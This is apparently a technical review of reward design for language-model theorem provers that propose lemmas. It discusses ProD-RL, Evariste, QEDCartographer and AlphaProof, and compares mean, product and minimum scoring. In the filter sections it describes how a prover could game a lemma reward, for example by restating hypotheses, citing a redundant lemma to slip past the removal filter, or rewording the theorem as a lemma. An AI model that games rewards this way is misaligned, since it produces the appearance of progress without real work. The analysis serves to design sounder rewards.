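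| Model | AFP test | AFP 2023 | MiniF2F validation | MiniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lemmas, fine-tuned | 43.4 | 39.4 | 46.3 | 40.6 |
| No lemmas, reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 37.7 | 40.6 | 38.9 |
| Lemmas, fine-tuned | 40.8 | 36.5 | 44.7 | 39.3 |
| Lemmas, reinforcement learning (ProD-RL) | 45.5 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 39.3 |

The paper's headline result is the difference between the last two rows, where ProD-RL did better than the fine-tuned model with lemmas by 4.7 percentage points on AFP test and by 3.0 on AFP 2023. But learning to propose lemmas had made the fine-tuned model worse, and more than half of the gain on AFP test only makes up for this loss. Dong and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of proposing correct lemmas distracted the model from learning to write direct proofs.

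ProD-RL beats the best model without lemmas by 2.1 points on AFP test, or about 90 theorems, and by 0.1 points on AFP 2023, or about two theorems. The second difference is too small to be meaningful. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps clearly only when the test theorems resemble the training theorems.

On MiniF2F, the fine-tuned model without lemmas was the best of the four, and ProD-RL failed to propose meaningful lemmas. One explanation Dong and colleagues offer is that competition problems at this level do not usually need a hierarchy of lemmas. Training on lemmas can't fully explain the poor result, because reinforcement learning without lemmas lowered the validation score more, by 5.7 points compared with 3.3 with lemmas. Further training on the AFP may have made both models worse at other kinds of mathematics.

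ProD-RL's gains on the AFP test set came mostly from theorems of low or medium difficulty, whose human proofs have at most two levels of lemmas. On theorems with deeper proofs, models with and without lemmas had low success rates, and ProD-RL had no significant advantage. This is disappointing because the argument for partial credit is strongest for theorems that the prover can't yet prove. The new lemmas typically didn't involve complex ideas. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the size of the model and dataset, and to the many human-written lemmas in the AFP that are also about basic properties.

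The model did worse after 15 rounds of training than after 10, possibly because training was unstable, but every version tested beat the fine-tuned model with lemmas.

### What the comparison isolates

The most informative comparison is between reinforcement learning with and without lemmas, using the same theorems and training settings. Training without lemmas lowered the success rate by 1.0 point on AFP test and 1.7 points on AFP 2023, while training with lemmas raised both rates. This is reasonable evidence that something about proposing and proving lemmas made reinforcement learning more useful on this material.

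The comparison between ProD-RL and the run without lemmas is weaker evidence for partial credit in particular, because the two differ in several ways at once. ProD-RL proposes lemmas, trains on their proofs when the theorem stays unproved, weights decompositions by value estimates, forces lemma proposals, and adds versions of proofs with the lemmas given. A run that kept all of this but discarded the proved lemmas whenever the target theorem stayed unproved would isolate partial credit. If that run did as well as ProD-RL, the benefit would come from decomposition and not from credit for failed attempts. Dong and colleagues' four models include neither this run nor one with expert iteration's weights, which would test the value estimates.

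The before-and-after comparison is also inexact, because it compares two ways of training rather than one model before and after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models went through the human examples twice, while ProD-RL went through them once before starting reinforcement learning. ProD-RL then continued to train on the human proofs of the theorems it sampled, but the 20 rounds of reinforcement learning drew only 100,000 theorems, while a second pass would have covered all 312,000 examples. Human proofs therefore made up a smaller part of ProD-RL's training.

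The numbers of attempts are not directly comparable either. A model without lemmas generates a single proof per attempt, while ProD-RL generates a tree that can contain many proofs, and the system may combine parts of all 16 trees. ProD-RL may therefore generate considerably more text per theorem. A model without lemmas could have used the same computation for more attempts, which might have removed some or all of the 2.1-point difference.

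### Solved subgoals from a proof search

An earlier experiment came closer to testing the value of proved subgoals alone. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), Lample, Lachaux and colleagues trained a prover called Evariste. It tries several tactics on each goal, then several more on the resulting subgoals, building a large branching record of the search. A goal counts as solved if some tactic closes it or reduces it to subgoals that are all solved. A search can therefore solve many subgoals, some of them on branches that led nowhere, without proving the theorem.

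Evariste learns which tactic to use from pairs of a goal and a tactic. By default, Lample and colleagues take these pairs only from the minimal proof of the target theorem, meaning the one with the fewest steps, so a failed search contributes none. For the tactic model, this is as strict as a binary reward. They also tried taking pairs from proofs of every solved goal. In both settings, they compared using all the proofs the search found with using only the minimal ones.

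They ran the comparison in Metamath, a proof system whose only rule is substitution, and in Equations, a simple system they built for proving identities and inequalities. The Metamath columns give the percentages proved within eight attempts, and the last column gives the percentage of identities the prover solved at least once during training.

| Source of the training pairs | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
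|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently visited goals, solved or not | 51.6 | 54.4 | 37.5 |
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4 | 54.8 | 37.5 |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 61.2 | 57.2 | 40.6 |
| Minimal proof of the theorem | 68.6 | 57.4 | 71.3 |
| Minimal proofs of every solved goal | 65.0 | 58.8 | 78.1 |

Training on every solved goal gave a better result than training on the theorem alone in five of the six comparisons. With minimal proofs, it raised the score by 6.8 points on Equations and 1.4 on Metamath's test theorems, but lowered it by 3.6 on the validation theorems. Evariste had practised on the validation theorems but not on the test theorems. Perhaps solved subgoals help the prover generalize, while proofs of the practised theorems help it prove those same theorems again. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

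The choice of proof mattered much more. Using only minimal proofs raised the score in every comparison, by 1.6 to 37.5 points. Before this training, the Metamath model had scored 61.0% on the validation theorems and 55.8% on the test theorems, so training on all proofs of the theorem seems to have made it worse. A model that imitates long, roundabout proofs learns to take unnecessary steps, even though the proofs are correct.

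ProD-RL's length penalty serves a similar purpose but is mild. A proof of length 200 gets 90% of full weight, and one of length 1,000 gets 61%. If Evariste's results carry over to provers that write whole proofs, ProD-RL might do better with a stronger preference for short proofs. But this would favor easy lemmas even more, since they have the shortest proofs.

Evariste's credit for solved subgoals is closer to expert iteration's than to ProD-RL's. If a tactic produces two subgoals and the search solves only one, the proof of that subgoal can become training data, but the tactic gets no credit. This matters because Evariste often has some freedom in choosing its subgoals. To prove 2 + 2 = 4 in Metamath, for example, it can use the rule that A = C follows from A = B and C = B, but it has to supply B itself. A bad choice of B may make one subgoal easy and the other impossible, and training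 on the proof of the easy one does not teach the prover to choose that B again.

This comparison only partly answers the question about partial credit, because the solved goals include side branches of successful searches as well as subgoals from failed ones, and the results do not show which of these helped. Lample and colleagues did not repeat the comparison in Lean.

Lample and colleagues have clearer evidence about goals that stay unsolved. Evariste has a second model, the critic, which estimates each goal's value to guide the search. The search multiplies the estimates of the subgoals, much as ProD-RL's weight does for lemmas. They train the critic toward 1 on solved goals, toward 0 on goals that have run out of options, and toward the search's own estimate on goals that are still open. When they counted open goals as 0 instead, the success rate on Equations fell from 78.1% to 63.1%,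 below the 65.6% they got with no critic. On Metamath the change made little difference.

ProD-RL trains its value model on the stricter target, where a lemma without a complete proof counts as 0. This may be less harmful for a value model, because it is meant to predict how often the prover succeeds, and the zeros and ones average out to that rate over many attempts. But when a new lemma has had only one or two attempts, a zero is weak evidence that the prover can't prove it, and the parent proof may lose credit as a result.

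Dong and colleagues report that training their 7-billion-parameter model took under 36 GPU days, compared with more than 1,000 for the 600-million-parameter model of Lample and colleagues. A large search reduces the need for partial credit because it can combine the solved parts of many attempts into complete proofs. By default, Evariste trains its tactic model only on proofs of the target theorem. With this training, it eventually solved 91.3% of the identities in Equations, while the model without it never exceeded 36% with a similar number of attempts.

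### Lemmas as a source of new training data

*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4*, a 2025 workshop paper, applies the lemma-based approach to Lean and reports a more favorable result than ProD-RL's. It finds that reinforcement learning can train a model to decompose proofs, and that using lemmas helps training progress past the point where it would otherwise level off. With a model of about 7 billion parameters, the approach used samples more efficiently and scaled better than writing whole proofs.

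The paper gives two reasons for the continued improvement. A prover that works through lemmas makes more varied attempts, which helps exploration, and the lemmas it produces serve as new training problems. Dong and colleagues gave much the same explanation for why reinforcement learning improved their model only when it could propose lemmas.

If this explanation is right, a lemma is worth training on when the prover learns something from its proof that it will use elsewhere, even if the lemma brings it no closer to the target theorem. Side lemmas then look less like a flaw in the reward, but they have to be judged by what the prover learns from them. A lemma the prover can already prove every time adds almost nothing as a training problem, however relevant it is to the theorem.

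Partial credit for proved lemmas is still unusual, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the typical reward in theorem proving as binary.

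## Restated hypotheses and easy side lemmas

Training on proved lemmas helps only if the lemmas are worth proving. The following unfinished proof of `odd_square` consists entirely of the empty lemmas described in the first section:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n k : ℤ) (hn : n = 2 * k + 1) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  have r : n = 2 * k + 1 := hn
  have s : 0 ≤ n ^ 2 := by positivity
  have t : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
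    sorry
  exact t
```

The tactic `positivity` proves that an expression can't be negative. Lean rightly compiles this file with a warning about `sorry`, because it checks whether each step follows, not whether it helps. But the attempt makes no progress, since `r` restates the hypothesis, `s` is a side lemma, and `t` restates the target theorem. As in the original version, two of the three lemmas have proofs and the third doesn't, so a reward that counts proved lemmas gives both versions the same score.

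With the formula of Zimmer and colleagues and λ = 0.1, `r` and `s` would earn 0.1 each. ProD-RL, the Isabelle prover from the previous section, would train on the proofs of both at nearly full weight. (Its lemmas are separate theorems, so `r` would become "if n = 2k + 1, then n = 2k + 1".) Without a safeguard, ProD-RL would also train on the proof of the theorem, weighted by the product of the value estimates for the three lemmas. The estimates for `r` and `s` would be close to 1, and the estimate for `t` would be the same as for the theorem itself. If the prover has a 5% chance of proving the theorem, a proof that merely copies it as a lemma would get a weight of about 0.05. A failed direct proof gets 0, so the prover would learn to copy hard theorems.

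### ProD-RL's two filters

To prevent this, Dong and colleagues discard a parent proof if one of its lemmas directly implies the theorem. This implication filter catches `t`, since their example is a lemma with exactly the same statement as the theorem.

They don't define "directly", and the definition determines which restatements the filter catches. Suppose the prover replaces `t` with the lemma that n² − 1 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 8. In Lean this is a different statement, although one call to `omega` proves either from the other. A filter that only compares text would miss the reworded copy, but one that runs an automatic tactic to derive the theorem from the lemma would catch it.

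However, the stricter version would also discard some useful lemmas. One example comes from the theorem that the sum of the first m odd numbers is always a perfect square. Direct induction fails because knowing that one sum is a square doesn't show that adding the next odd number gives another. The usual remedy is to prove by induction the lemma that the sum is m². This lemma directly implies the theorem, but it also contains the main idea of the proof.

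Neither version helps with `r`, because a restated hypothesis implies the theorem no more directly than the hypothesis itself did.

ProD-RL's other safeguard, a removal filter, targets lemmas that the parent proof does not need. It deletes all references to a lemma and rechecks the proof. If the proof still passes, the filter removes the lemma. This catches `s`, which nothing refers to. It also catches `r`, as long as the rest of the proof uses `hn`.

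But a prover can make `r` look necessary by citing it. In the original version, the proof of `h1` is `rw [hn]; ring`. If the prover writes `rw [r]; ring` instead, deleting the reference to `r` leaves `ring` with an equation it can't prove, so the filter keeps the lemma. The filter would detect the redundancy only if it replaced `r` with `hn`. This trick would always increase a reward that adds up proved lemmas, but the prover gains little from it in ProD-RL, because each extra lemma multiplies the parent's weight by a number below 1.

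A Lean version of the removal filter would need to delete the lemma itself, not just references to it. In `odd_square`, the proof of `h3` is the single tactic `omega`, which uses `h2` from the hypotheses without naming it. Deleting references to `h2` would leave that proof unchanged, so the filter would discard `h2`, the only lemma in the theorem that contains an idea.

A more serious limitation is that the removal filter needs a parent proof that correctly derives the theorem from its lemmas, even if the prover fails to prove one of them. If the derivation is wrong, it stays wrong after a lemma is deleted, so the filter can't be used to assess any of the lemmas.

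Even when the filter removes a lemma `s` from the parent's proof, ProD-RL probably still trains on the proof of `s`. Dong and colleagues don't say so, but they create a training example for each proof generated at the start of the round, before the filters run. If so, the prover can still learn to prove `s`, and the filter only keeps it from learning to propose `s` in the parent's proof.

### The lemmas ProD-RL trained on

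Dong and colleagues examined some of the new lemmas by hand and describe two types of doubtful value. In the first, the model rephrased a lemma from its training data. For example, one AFP file contains `icard_mono`, the lemma that if A is a subset of B, then A is no larger than B. The model proposed the same lemma in Isabelle's longer format, which puts the assumption and the conclusion on separate lines. Its version has the same name, so the model had probably memorized the lemma during fine-tuning.

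Neither filter is designed to catch this, and it isn't clear that a filter should. ProD-RL hides many supporting lemmas so that the prover has to propose them itself. Recalling a suitable lemma may be a good way to prove a theorem, even though it isn't a discovery.

The second type is a new lemma in a failed proof. The example is that the shortest path between two vertices of a graph is no longer than any path connecting them. The model proposed this lemma while trying to prove that the shortest path from a vertex to itself has length 0. Its proof of that theorem contained a few mistakes, but it proved the lemma separately, and ProD-RL trained the model on it. Dong and colleagues list the lemma as "novel but not useful to the original proof".

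This judgment of the lemma seems a little harsh. The path that never leaves the vertex has length 0, so if it counts as a connecting path, the lemma shows that the shortest path can't be longer than 0, which is nearly the whole theorem. Withholding credit from every lemma in a broken proof would lose good lemmas like this one, but crediting all of them would also reward lemmas like `s`, since the checker gives the same verdict on both.

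Dong and colleagues concede that a rephrased lemma is not fundamentally useful for proving new theorems, but they defend training on it as data augmentation, the common practice of adding varied copies of existing examples to the training data. This is reasonable, since a prover should be able to handle a statement in either format.

Easy lemmas can crowd out hard ones. ProD-RL updates its model on 128 examples at a time. A one-line proof of an easy lemma gets nearly full weight, while a promising decomposition of a hard theorem might get 0.27, as in the previous section's example. A batch made up mostly of facts like `s` leaves little room for anything harder. This harm is limited because training on a proof barely changes the model if the model already assigns it a probability close to 1. But the time spent generating and checking these proofs is still lost.

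Dong and colleagues didn't measure how much this matters, and they left making the model focus on more challenging theorems to future work. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a Lean prover that trains on proofs from its own searches, but only after they have been filtered by "measures of nontriviality".

### Trying the easy proofs first

One way to find trivial lemmas is to try to prove them without the model. Lean's `assumption` tactic closes a goal if one of the hypotheses already states it. It proves `r` even if the rest of the proof cites `r`, so it catches a restatement that the removal filter would keep. But the prover can easily evade this test by swapping the two sides of the equation and writing 2k + 1 = n. `assumption` then fails, and the test needs a stronger tactic such as `omega`.

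Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a more extensive test for a different purpose, judging whether the theorems in a mathematical paper are new. The program first looks for each statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. If that search finds nothing, it tries `exact?`, a tactic that looks for an existing theorem to close the goal. This would catch `s`, because Mathlib already has a theorem that squares are not negative. The program then runs six automatic tactics in turn (`decide`, `norm_num`, `simp`, `omega`, `tauto` and `aesop`) and classifies the statement as trivial if any of them proves it.

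The time limit is 30 seconds for `aesop` and 10 seconds for each of the others, so a lemma that none of the six proves can take up to 80 seconds to test. ProD-RL sampled 100,000 theorems during training. If each produced one such lemma, testing them one after another could take about 93 days. A training system would need shorter limits or to run many tests in parallel.

The results also need careful interpretation. Porto found that `norm_num` proves the square root of 2 is irrational because the tactic includes a shortcut for exactly that fact. Porto's remedy is to skip `norm_num` whenever a statement contains the word `Irrational`. Depending on the definitions used, `aesop` may prove one formal version of a theorem in seconds, while another would take ten times longer than the limit allows. Some easy facts may also slip through because the list leaves out `ring`, which proves (n + 1)² =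 n² + 2n + 1 in one step.

These tests therefore measure whether the tactics can prove a statement, not how deep it is. That may be good enough for choosing training examples. If one tactic proves that the square root of 2 is irrational, a prover has little to gain from practising the proof. But the prover may still deserve credit for proposing a lemma that is easy to prove. In `odd_square`, `omega` alone proves `h3`, but the proof as written still needs `h3`. A triviality test is safer for deciding which lemma proofs to train on than for penalizing the parent proofs that propose such lemmas.

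A simpler option is to tell the model not to propose empty lemmas. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents whose instructions say that lemmas "must do real work" and must not trivially restate the current proof state. The model must also name the theorems that each lemma will serve, and the lemma can't be used to prove any others. Naming a theorem doesn't guarantee that the lemma helps prove it, though, and a model in training might learn to ignore the instructions if empty lemmas earned a reward.

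### Counting only the lemmas that a proof uses

A more thorough set of tests comes from a system that rewards lemmas only in complete proofs. Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite Lean proofs that were already correct. One of their objectives was to divide a proof into more lemmas. Since the score is a count, a model could inflate it with lines like `r` and `s`, so a lemma has to pass four tests:

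- It does not duplicate an earlier goal. The system compares goals after unfolding definitions, replacing variable names with standard ones and sorting the hypotheses.
- It does not restate the goal it helps to prove, which the system checks in a similar way.
- Its proof has more than two steps, which excludes lemmas that a single automatic tactic can prove.
- The main proof uses it, or another lemma that counts uses it.

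The usage test counts a lemma only if the main proof uses it, directly or through other lemmas. In the original `odd_square`, the main proof uses `h1` and `h3`, and `h3` uses `h2`, so all three pass. Nothing uses `s`, so it fails. If the prover derived a new fact from `s`, neither `s` nor the new fact would count unless the main proof used the new fact.

A similar duplicate test for Isabelle should treat the two versions of `icard_mono` as the same lemma. In Lean, the test should also flag "there is an integer c with n² − 1 = 8c" as a copy of the target theorem, because Lean defines divisibility that way. But it would not flag the version about remainders, which has a different definition. A prover could state that version as a lemma, prove it with the full argument, and derive the theorem from it in one step. The lemma would pass all four tests even though it only restates the theorem.

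The length test errs in the other direction. It would reject `h3`, which has a one-step proof, and apparently `h1`, which has two steps. It could even reject `h2`, because Mathlib contains a theorem that k(k + 1) is always even, and a prover can prove `h2` in one step if it cites that theorem by name.

One example in the paper shows how an easy side lemma may still be counted. The theorem is that one system of modal logic proves everything that another does. In the rewritten proof, lemma `h_2` establishes that the stronger system has all the axioms of the weaker one, and `h_1` establishes that this implies the theorem. The substance of the proof is in `h_2`, because `h_1` only applies a general library fact to these two systems. A prover could add a lemma of the form "`h_2` implies the theorem" to almost any proof. The published restatement test seems to rule out `h_1`, since removing its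 assumption leaves exactly the theorem, but the paper's diagram marks both lemmas as counted. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards do not eliminate every debatable decomposition.

Still, the tests seem to have kept the model from greatly inflating the number of lemmas. After three rounds of training, the best of 16 rewrites had on average 0.143 more counted lemmas than the original proof, or about one more for every seven theorems. After a fourth round, the figure fell to 0.096. If the model had found an easy way to produce lemmas that count, it would probably have added many more. Ahuja and colleagues did not ask the maintainers of Lean libraries whether the new proofs were better.

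Like ProD-RL's removal filter, the usage test can be used for partial credit only when there is a working main proof. The other three tests apply to any proved lemma.

An alternative is to reward a lemma for how often later proofs use it. This would not require its parent proof to be correct, but it could favor the most basic facts, because frequent use is a poor measure of mathematical content. Porto cites a network analysis of about 308,000 Mathlib entries in which the second most cited entry, with 69,580 citations, is the fact that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, a classic result of number theory, is not among the top hundred.

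### Giving more credit for hard lemmas

A system can also estimate how hard a lemma is by having the prover attempt it several times. Dong and Ma, who also worked on ProD-RL, used this method in *STP* (2025), where one language model acts as both a conjecturer that invents statements and a prover that tries to prove them. The conjecturer trains only on statements that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. This excludes both easy statements and false ones, since the prover never proves false statements.

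STP also removes duplicates and requires each proof to use a lemma that the conjecturer received as a starting point. It drops the 20% of statements with the lowest ratio of proof length to statement length, because a long statement with a short proof is likely to be complicated without being difficult.

A lemma reward could account for difficulty in a similar way. ProD-RL already has a value estimate V for every lemma, so it could multiply the weight of a lemma's proof by 1 − V. The proof of `h1`, with an estimate of 0.9, would then get a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, and a proved lemma with an estimate of 0.3 would get 0.7. The parent proof could keep its current weight, which is higher when the lemmas look provable. The prover would then learn to propose lemmas it can probably prove, but would train mostly on the harder ones.

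GRPO has a similar effect if the prover makes a separate group of attempts, say eight, at each lemma. If all eight attempts at an easy lemma succeed, their advantages are all zero and the prover learns nothing from the lemma. If seven succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 0.38, and if only one succeeds, it gets about 2.65. But the prover has to make eight attempts at a lemma to find out that it is too easy.

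*Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a Lean prover that stores its lemmas in a pool and records how hard each one was to prove, so it can retrieve the hardest. The prover uses the pool to work on difficult problems, not to compute a reward.

A statement can be hard for uninteresting reasons, which weakens all these measures. Suppose a prover can prove each of 14 unrelated facts 90% of the time. If its successes are independent, it will prove a single statement that joins all 14 with "and" only about 23% of the time. That rate falls within STP's range, although none of the facts is difficult. The length filter might not remove the statement either, because its proof would also be long.

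### Evidence of drift toward empty statements

The closest evidence on drift comes from systems that generate their own theorems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which presents another conjecture generator, reports that STP's conjectures tended to cluster on particular topics even when the starting statements were varied. This is a loss of variety, but the conjectures may still have been difficult.

LeanConjecturer generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 Lean files, and Porto reports that 3,776 of them (31%) were both valid and non-trivial. This suggests that generated statements need a lot of filtering. The figure does not show how many of the rejected conjectures were trivial and how many were invalid, or whether the conjectures became more trivial over time.

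Model-generated statements can be useful despite these problems. Dong and Ma report that STP proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean Workbook, compared with 13.1% for the previous best result with expert iteration. This supports the argument that a statement can be worth practising even if it isn't needed to prove a particular theorem. But the comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the difficulty rule contributed.

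None of this evidence is about rewards for lemmas. STP and LeanConjecturer generate whole theorems, and both filter out easy ones. A reward that counts proved lemmas gives the same reward for an easy lemma as for a hard one, so a prover trained with it seems more likely to drift toward trivial statements. However, there appears to be no published measurement of such drift. Dong and colleagues report examples and the overall share of new lemmas, but not whether the lemmas became easier from one round to the next. They could test this by giving the lemmas from every round to one fixed prover, such as the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. If it proved a larger share of the later lemmas, that would suggest they had become easier.

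## Combining subgoal results into one score, and the problem of the single remaining gap

The tests in the previous section apply to each lemma separately, so a decomposition can pass them all and still leave nearly all the difficulty in one unproved lemma. Its credit then depends on how the reward function combines its lemmas' results into one score.

### Mean, product and minimum

Suppose a prover has a 2% chance of proving a hard theorem directly, and it finds two decompositions. Decomposition A consists of nine trivial lemmas, each with a 99% chance of being proved, and a tenth lemma as hard as the theorem. Decomposition B splits the difficulty between two lemmas, and the prover has a 30% chance of proving each. B is clearly more useful. The table shows how three simple rules score them.

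| Rule | Decomposition A | Decomposition B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.018 | 0.09 |
| Minimum | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Only the mean ranks A higher. Computed from actual results, the mean is the share of lemmas proved, which for A will usually be nine out of ten. The prover can raise this share by adding trivial lemmas. With 99 trivial lemmas and the same gap, it reaches 0.99. Each added lemma slightly lowers the product and leaves the minimum unchanged.

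If the prover's successes are independent, the product is the chance of proving every lemma with one attempt at each. By this measure, A (0.018) is slightly worse than no decomposition (0.02), while B is more than four times as good as no decomposition.

But lemmas from the same theorem are often related. If both halves of B need the same trick, the prover may prove both or neither, and its chance of proving both is then the minimum, 30%. The chance can't be higher, because proving every lemma includes proving the hardest. So the product suits unrelated lemmas, and the minimum suits lemmas that are either all proved or all missed. For a proof with ten cases, each with an 80% chance, the product is 0.11 and the minimum is 0.80. If one method handles all ten cases, using the product will wrongly discourage a sensible split.

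Both rules also understate how much B helps when the system can keep proofs from separate attempts. Ten attempts at each half of B prove both halves about 94% of the time, while 20 attempts at the theorem itself succeed 33% of the time. Ten attempts at each of A's ten lemmas, 100 in total, prove all of them only 18% of the time, which is no more often than ten attempts at the theorem itself succeed.

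### The effect on a GRPO update

Suppose four attempts at the theorem all fail. The first contains decomposition A with its nine trivial lemmas proved, the second contains B with one of its two halves proved, and the other two contain nothing useful. The shares of subgoals proved are 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.38. The first attempt gets an advantage of about 1.46 and the second about 0.40, so the update mainly trains the prover to write decompositions like A.

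The next table compares this rule with the other two, using the prover's true chances from the first table as the scores for A and B.

| Rule | Scores | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share proved | 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.46 | 0.40 | −0.93 |
| Product | 0.018, 0.09, 0, 0 | −0.24 | 1.70 | −0.73 |
| Minimum | 0.02, 0.30, 0, 0 | −0.47 | 1.73 | −0.63 |

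Using the share proved as the score can also do harm when an attempt succeeds. If one of the two empty attempts had been a complete proof with a score of 1, the advantages would be 1.02 for the proof, 0.76 for A, −0.25 for B and −1.52 for the remaining attempt. A would get three quarters as much credit as the complete proof, and the update would make the prover less likely to produce B.

The product and the minimum give A a negative advantage only because B is in the same group. If A were the only attempt with a score above zero, its advantage would be 1.73 under any of the three rules, because GRPO's normalization cancels the size of a lone nonzero score. ProD-RL avoids this problem and would give A a weight of only about 0.018.

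One possible fix for GRPO is to subtract the theorem's own value from the product and count negative results as zero. A would then score 0 and B 0.07, so a decomposition would earn credit only if it made the theorem easier to prove.

### Why the product needs value estimates

These scores use chances of success, which aren't known during training. After an attempt, the only information available is which lemmas the prover has proved. If each proved lemma counts as 1 and each unproved one as 0, both the product and the minimum are 1 when the prover has proved every lemma and 0 otherwise. As long as the theorem follows from the lemmas, this is the same as the binary reward, and A and B both score 0. Of the three rules, only the mean gives graded credit for actual results, and it favors A.

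Attempting each lemma several times and multiplying success rates instead of zeros and ones does not solve this. The product is above zero only if the prover has proved every lemma at least once, in which case it has already proved the theorem. To give an unproved theorem partial credit, the product must include a nonzero estimate for any lemma the prover has never proved, which has to come from something like a value model trained on other statements.

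Errors in the model's ratings then carry over into the score. In the example, the product ranks A above B if the model rates A's gap above about 0.10 instead of 0.02, while the minimum does so only if the rating is above 0.30. Training can make such errors more common, because the prover writes its own lemmas and gets a higher reward for wordings that the model overrates.

Small errors also compound in a product. If ten lemmas each have a true value of 0.80 and the model rates them at 0.88, the product is 0.28 instead of 0.11, while the mean and the minimum are off by only 0.08. With the minimum, however, a single lemma that the model underrates can determine the whole score.

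Evariste, the prover from *HyperTree Proof Search*, multiplies its critic's estimates for the open goals. In one run, Lample and colleagues replaced those estimates with a constant 0.5. The product then depended only on the number of open goals, with 0.5 for one and 0.25 for two, so A with its trivial lemmas proved would score higher than B with both halves open. Without the critic, the success rate fell from 57.4% to 52.2% on Metamath's test theorems, and by more on Equations. The estimates therefore helped the search, but this result does not show how a reward based on them would perform.

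A designer could also score the share of lemmas proved, weighting each lemma by its estimated difficulty, 1 − V. The nine trivial lemmas in A would have a combined weight of 0.09 and the gap a weight of 0.98, so A would score 0.08. B, with one half proved, would still score 0.5. This rule gives credit for lemmas actually proved, and it tolerates large errors in V for the gap, since A would overtake B only if that value exceeded 0.91. But it is sensitive to errors in V for easy lemmas. If V were 0.90 instead of 0.99 for each trivial lemma, A's score would rise to 0.48.

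### QEDCartographer's product of values

The most explicit argument for the product comes from Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, who use it in their Coq prover, QEDCartographer, instead of hand-made payments. Its value model learns a number V(s) between 0 and 1 for each goal s, with the target

V(s) = max_a γ ∏ V(s′)

Here a ranges over the tactics that a separate model suggests, the product runs over the subgoals s′ that tactic a leaves, and γ is a discount factor below 1. A tactic that closes the goal leaves no subgoals, so the product is empty and equals 1, and the goal's value is γ. The formula needs no separate reward term because this has the same effect as a reward of 1 for closing a goal.

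A goal that takes m more steps to prove has the value γ^m, so the value measures the length of the remaining proof, not the chance of finding it. The values of several goals multiply because their step counts add, and this holds whether or not the goals are independent.

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues illustrate this with a proof by induction that n + 0 = n, using γ = 0.9. The case n = 0 takes one step, so its value is 0.9. The general case takes five steps, so its value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The combined value is their product, 0.9⁶, or about 0.531, which corresponds to six remaining steps.

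The prover can't gain by creating and closing needless subgoals, because no value exceeds 1 and so an extra subgoal can never increase the product. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the prover has one goal left with the value 0.59 and states a side lemma that takes one step to prove. The product drops to 0.531, and proving the lemma only returns it to 0.59, so the prover has used two steps with no net gain.

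This argument assumes that the side lemma leaves the estimate for the main goal unchanged. But the prover can use a lemma as a hypothesis once it has stated it, and a learned model might rate the main goal as easier as a result. If the estimate rose from 0.59 to 0.66, equivalent to about one fewer step, the side lemma would produce a net gain in the score even if it were useless. An accurate model wouldn't raise its estimate for a useless lemma. In QEDCartographer, an inaccurate estimate could waste search steps, but it couldn't train the prover to state useless lemmas, because the values only guide the search and the model that suggests tactics learns from human proofs.

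The value model may also be least reliable on the gaps that matter most here, which are hard lemmas with long proofs. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues trained it on goals taken from human proofs. They left out goals with proofs of one or two steps, which did not help, and goals with proofs of six or more steps, which would have slowed training. The remaining 15,005 goals had human proofs of three to five steps, which gives them values between 0.59 and 0.73 with γ = 0.9. The model was also trained to give 0 to goals on which every suggested tactic fails. A hard lemma with a long proof should have a value between 0 and 0.59, such as 0.02, and the training included few examples like that.

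QEDCartographer (Sanchez-Stern et al., 2025) proved 21.4% of the test theorems in CoqGym, a collection of theorems from open-source Coq projects. Proverbot9001, the best earlier tool of its kind, proved 19.8%. The two tools' tactic models have the same design, so the gain probably comes mostly from the search.

A smaller experiment on CompCert, a verified C compiler, tests the values more directly. A search guided by them proved 22% more theorems than the same search guided by the tactic model's probabilities. This is good evidence that the learned values are useful, but little evidence about the product itself, because Sanchez-Stern and colleagues didn't compare it with the minimum or the mean.

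### The product in Evariste and the minimum in AlphaProof

Lample and colleagues interpret the values in Evariste's product as probabilities and assume independence "for simplicity". Solved goals count as 1, so the value of a partial proof depends only on the open goals.

In this scheme, solved lemmas add no credit of their own. Decomposition A, with its nine trivial lemmas solved, would have a value of 0.02, the same as the theorem. B would start at 0.09 and rise to 0.30 once the prover had solved one half. The product still gives graded credit because it combines known results for solved goals with estimates for open ones.

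Lample and colleagues also explain why each step of their search follows all the subgoals of a tactic together. One alternative treats proving as a two-player game, in which the prover chooses a tactic and an opponent chooses the subgoal the prover must tackle. Such a search can neglect a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible to prove. Evariste's estimates always include every subgoal, and if one is a dead end, the search discards the tactic that produced it.

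When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines their values by taking the minimum. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of −1 for each tactic, so the value of a goal is minus the number of steps left, and the lowest value belongs to the subgoal with the longest proof.

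Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals that take ten steps each, and another leaves subgoals of one and 19 steps. If each step scores −1, the sum is −20 in both cases, while the minimum is −10 for the even split and −19 for the uneven one. Hubert and colleagues call the sum a natural alternative, but they chose the minimum because it encourages splits into subgoals of balanced difficulty. QEDCartographer multiplies its subgoal values, which is equivalent to adding up the steps, so it would rate the two splits equally.

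The minimum's drawback is that it ignores every branch except the longest. If a prover adds five needless steps to the one-step branch, AlphaProof's value stays at −19, while a sum would fall by 5. Hubert and colleagues present the balance of subgoals as a reason for choosing the minimum, not as an experimental result.

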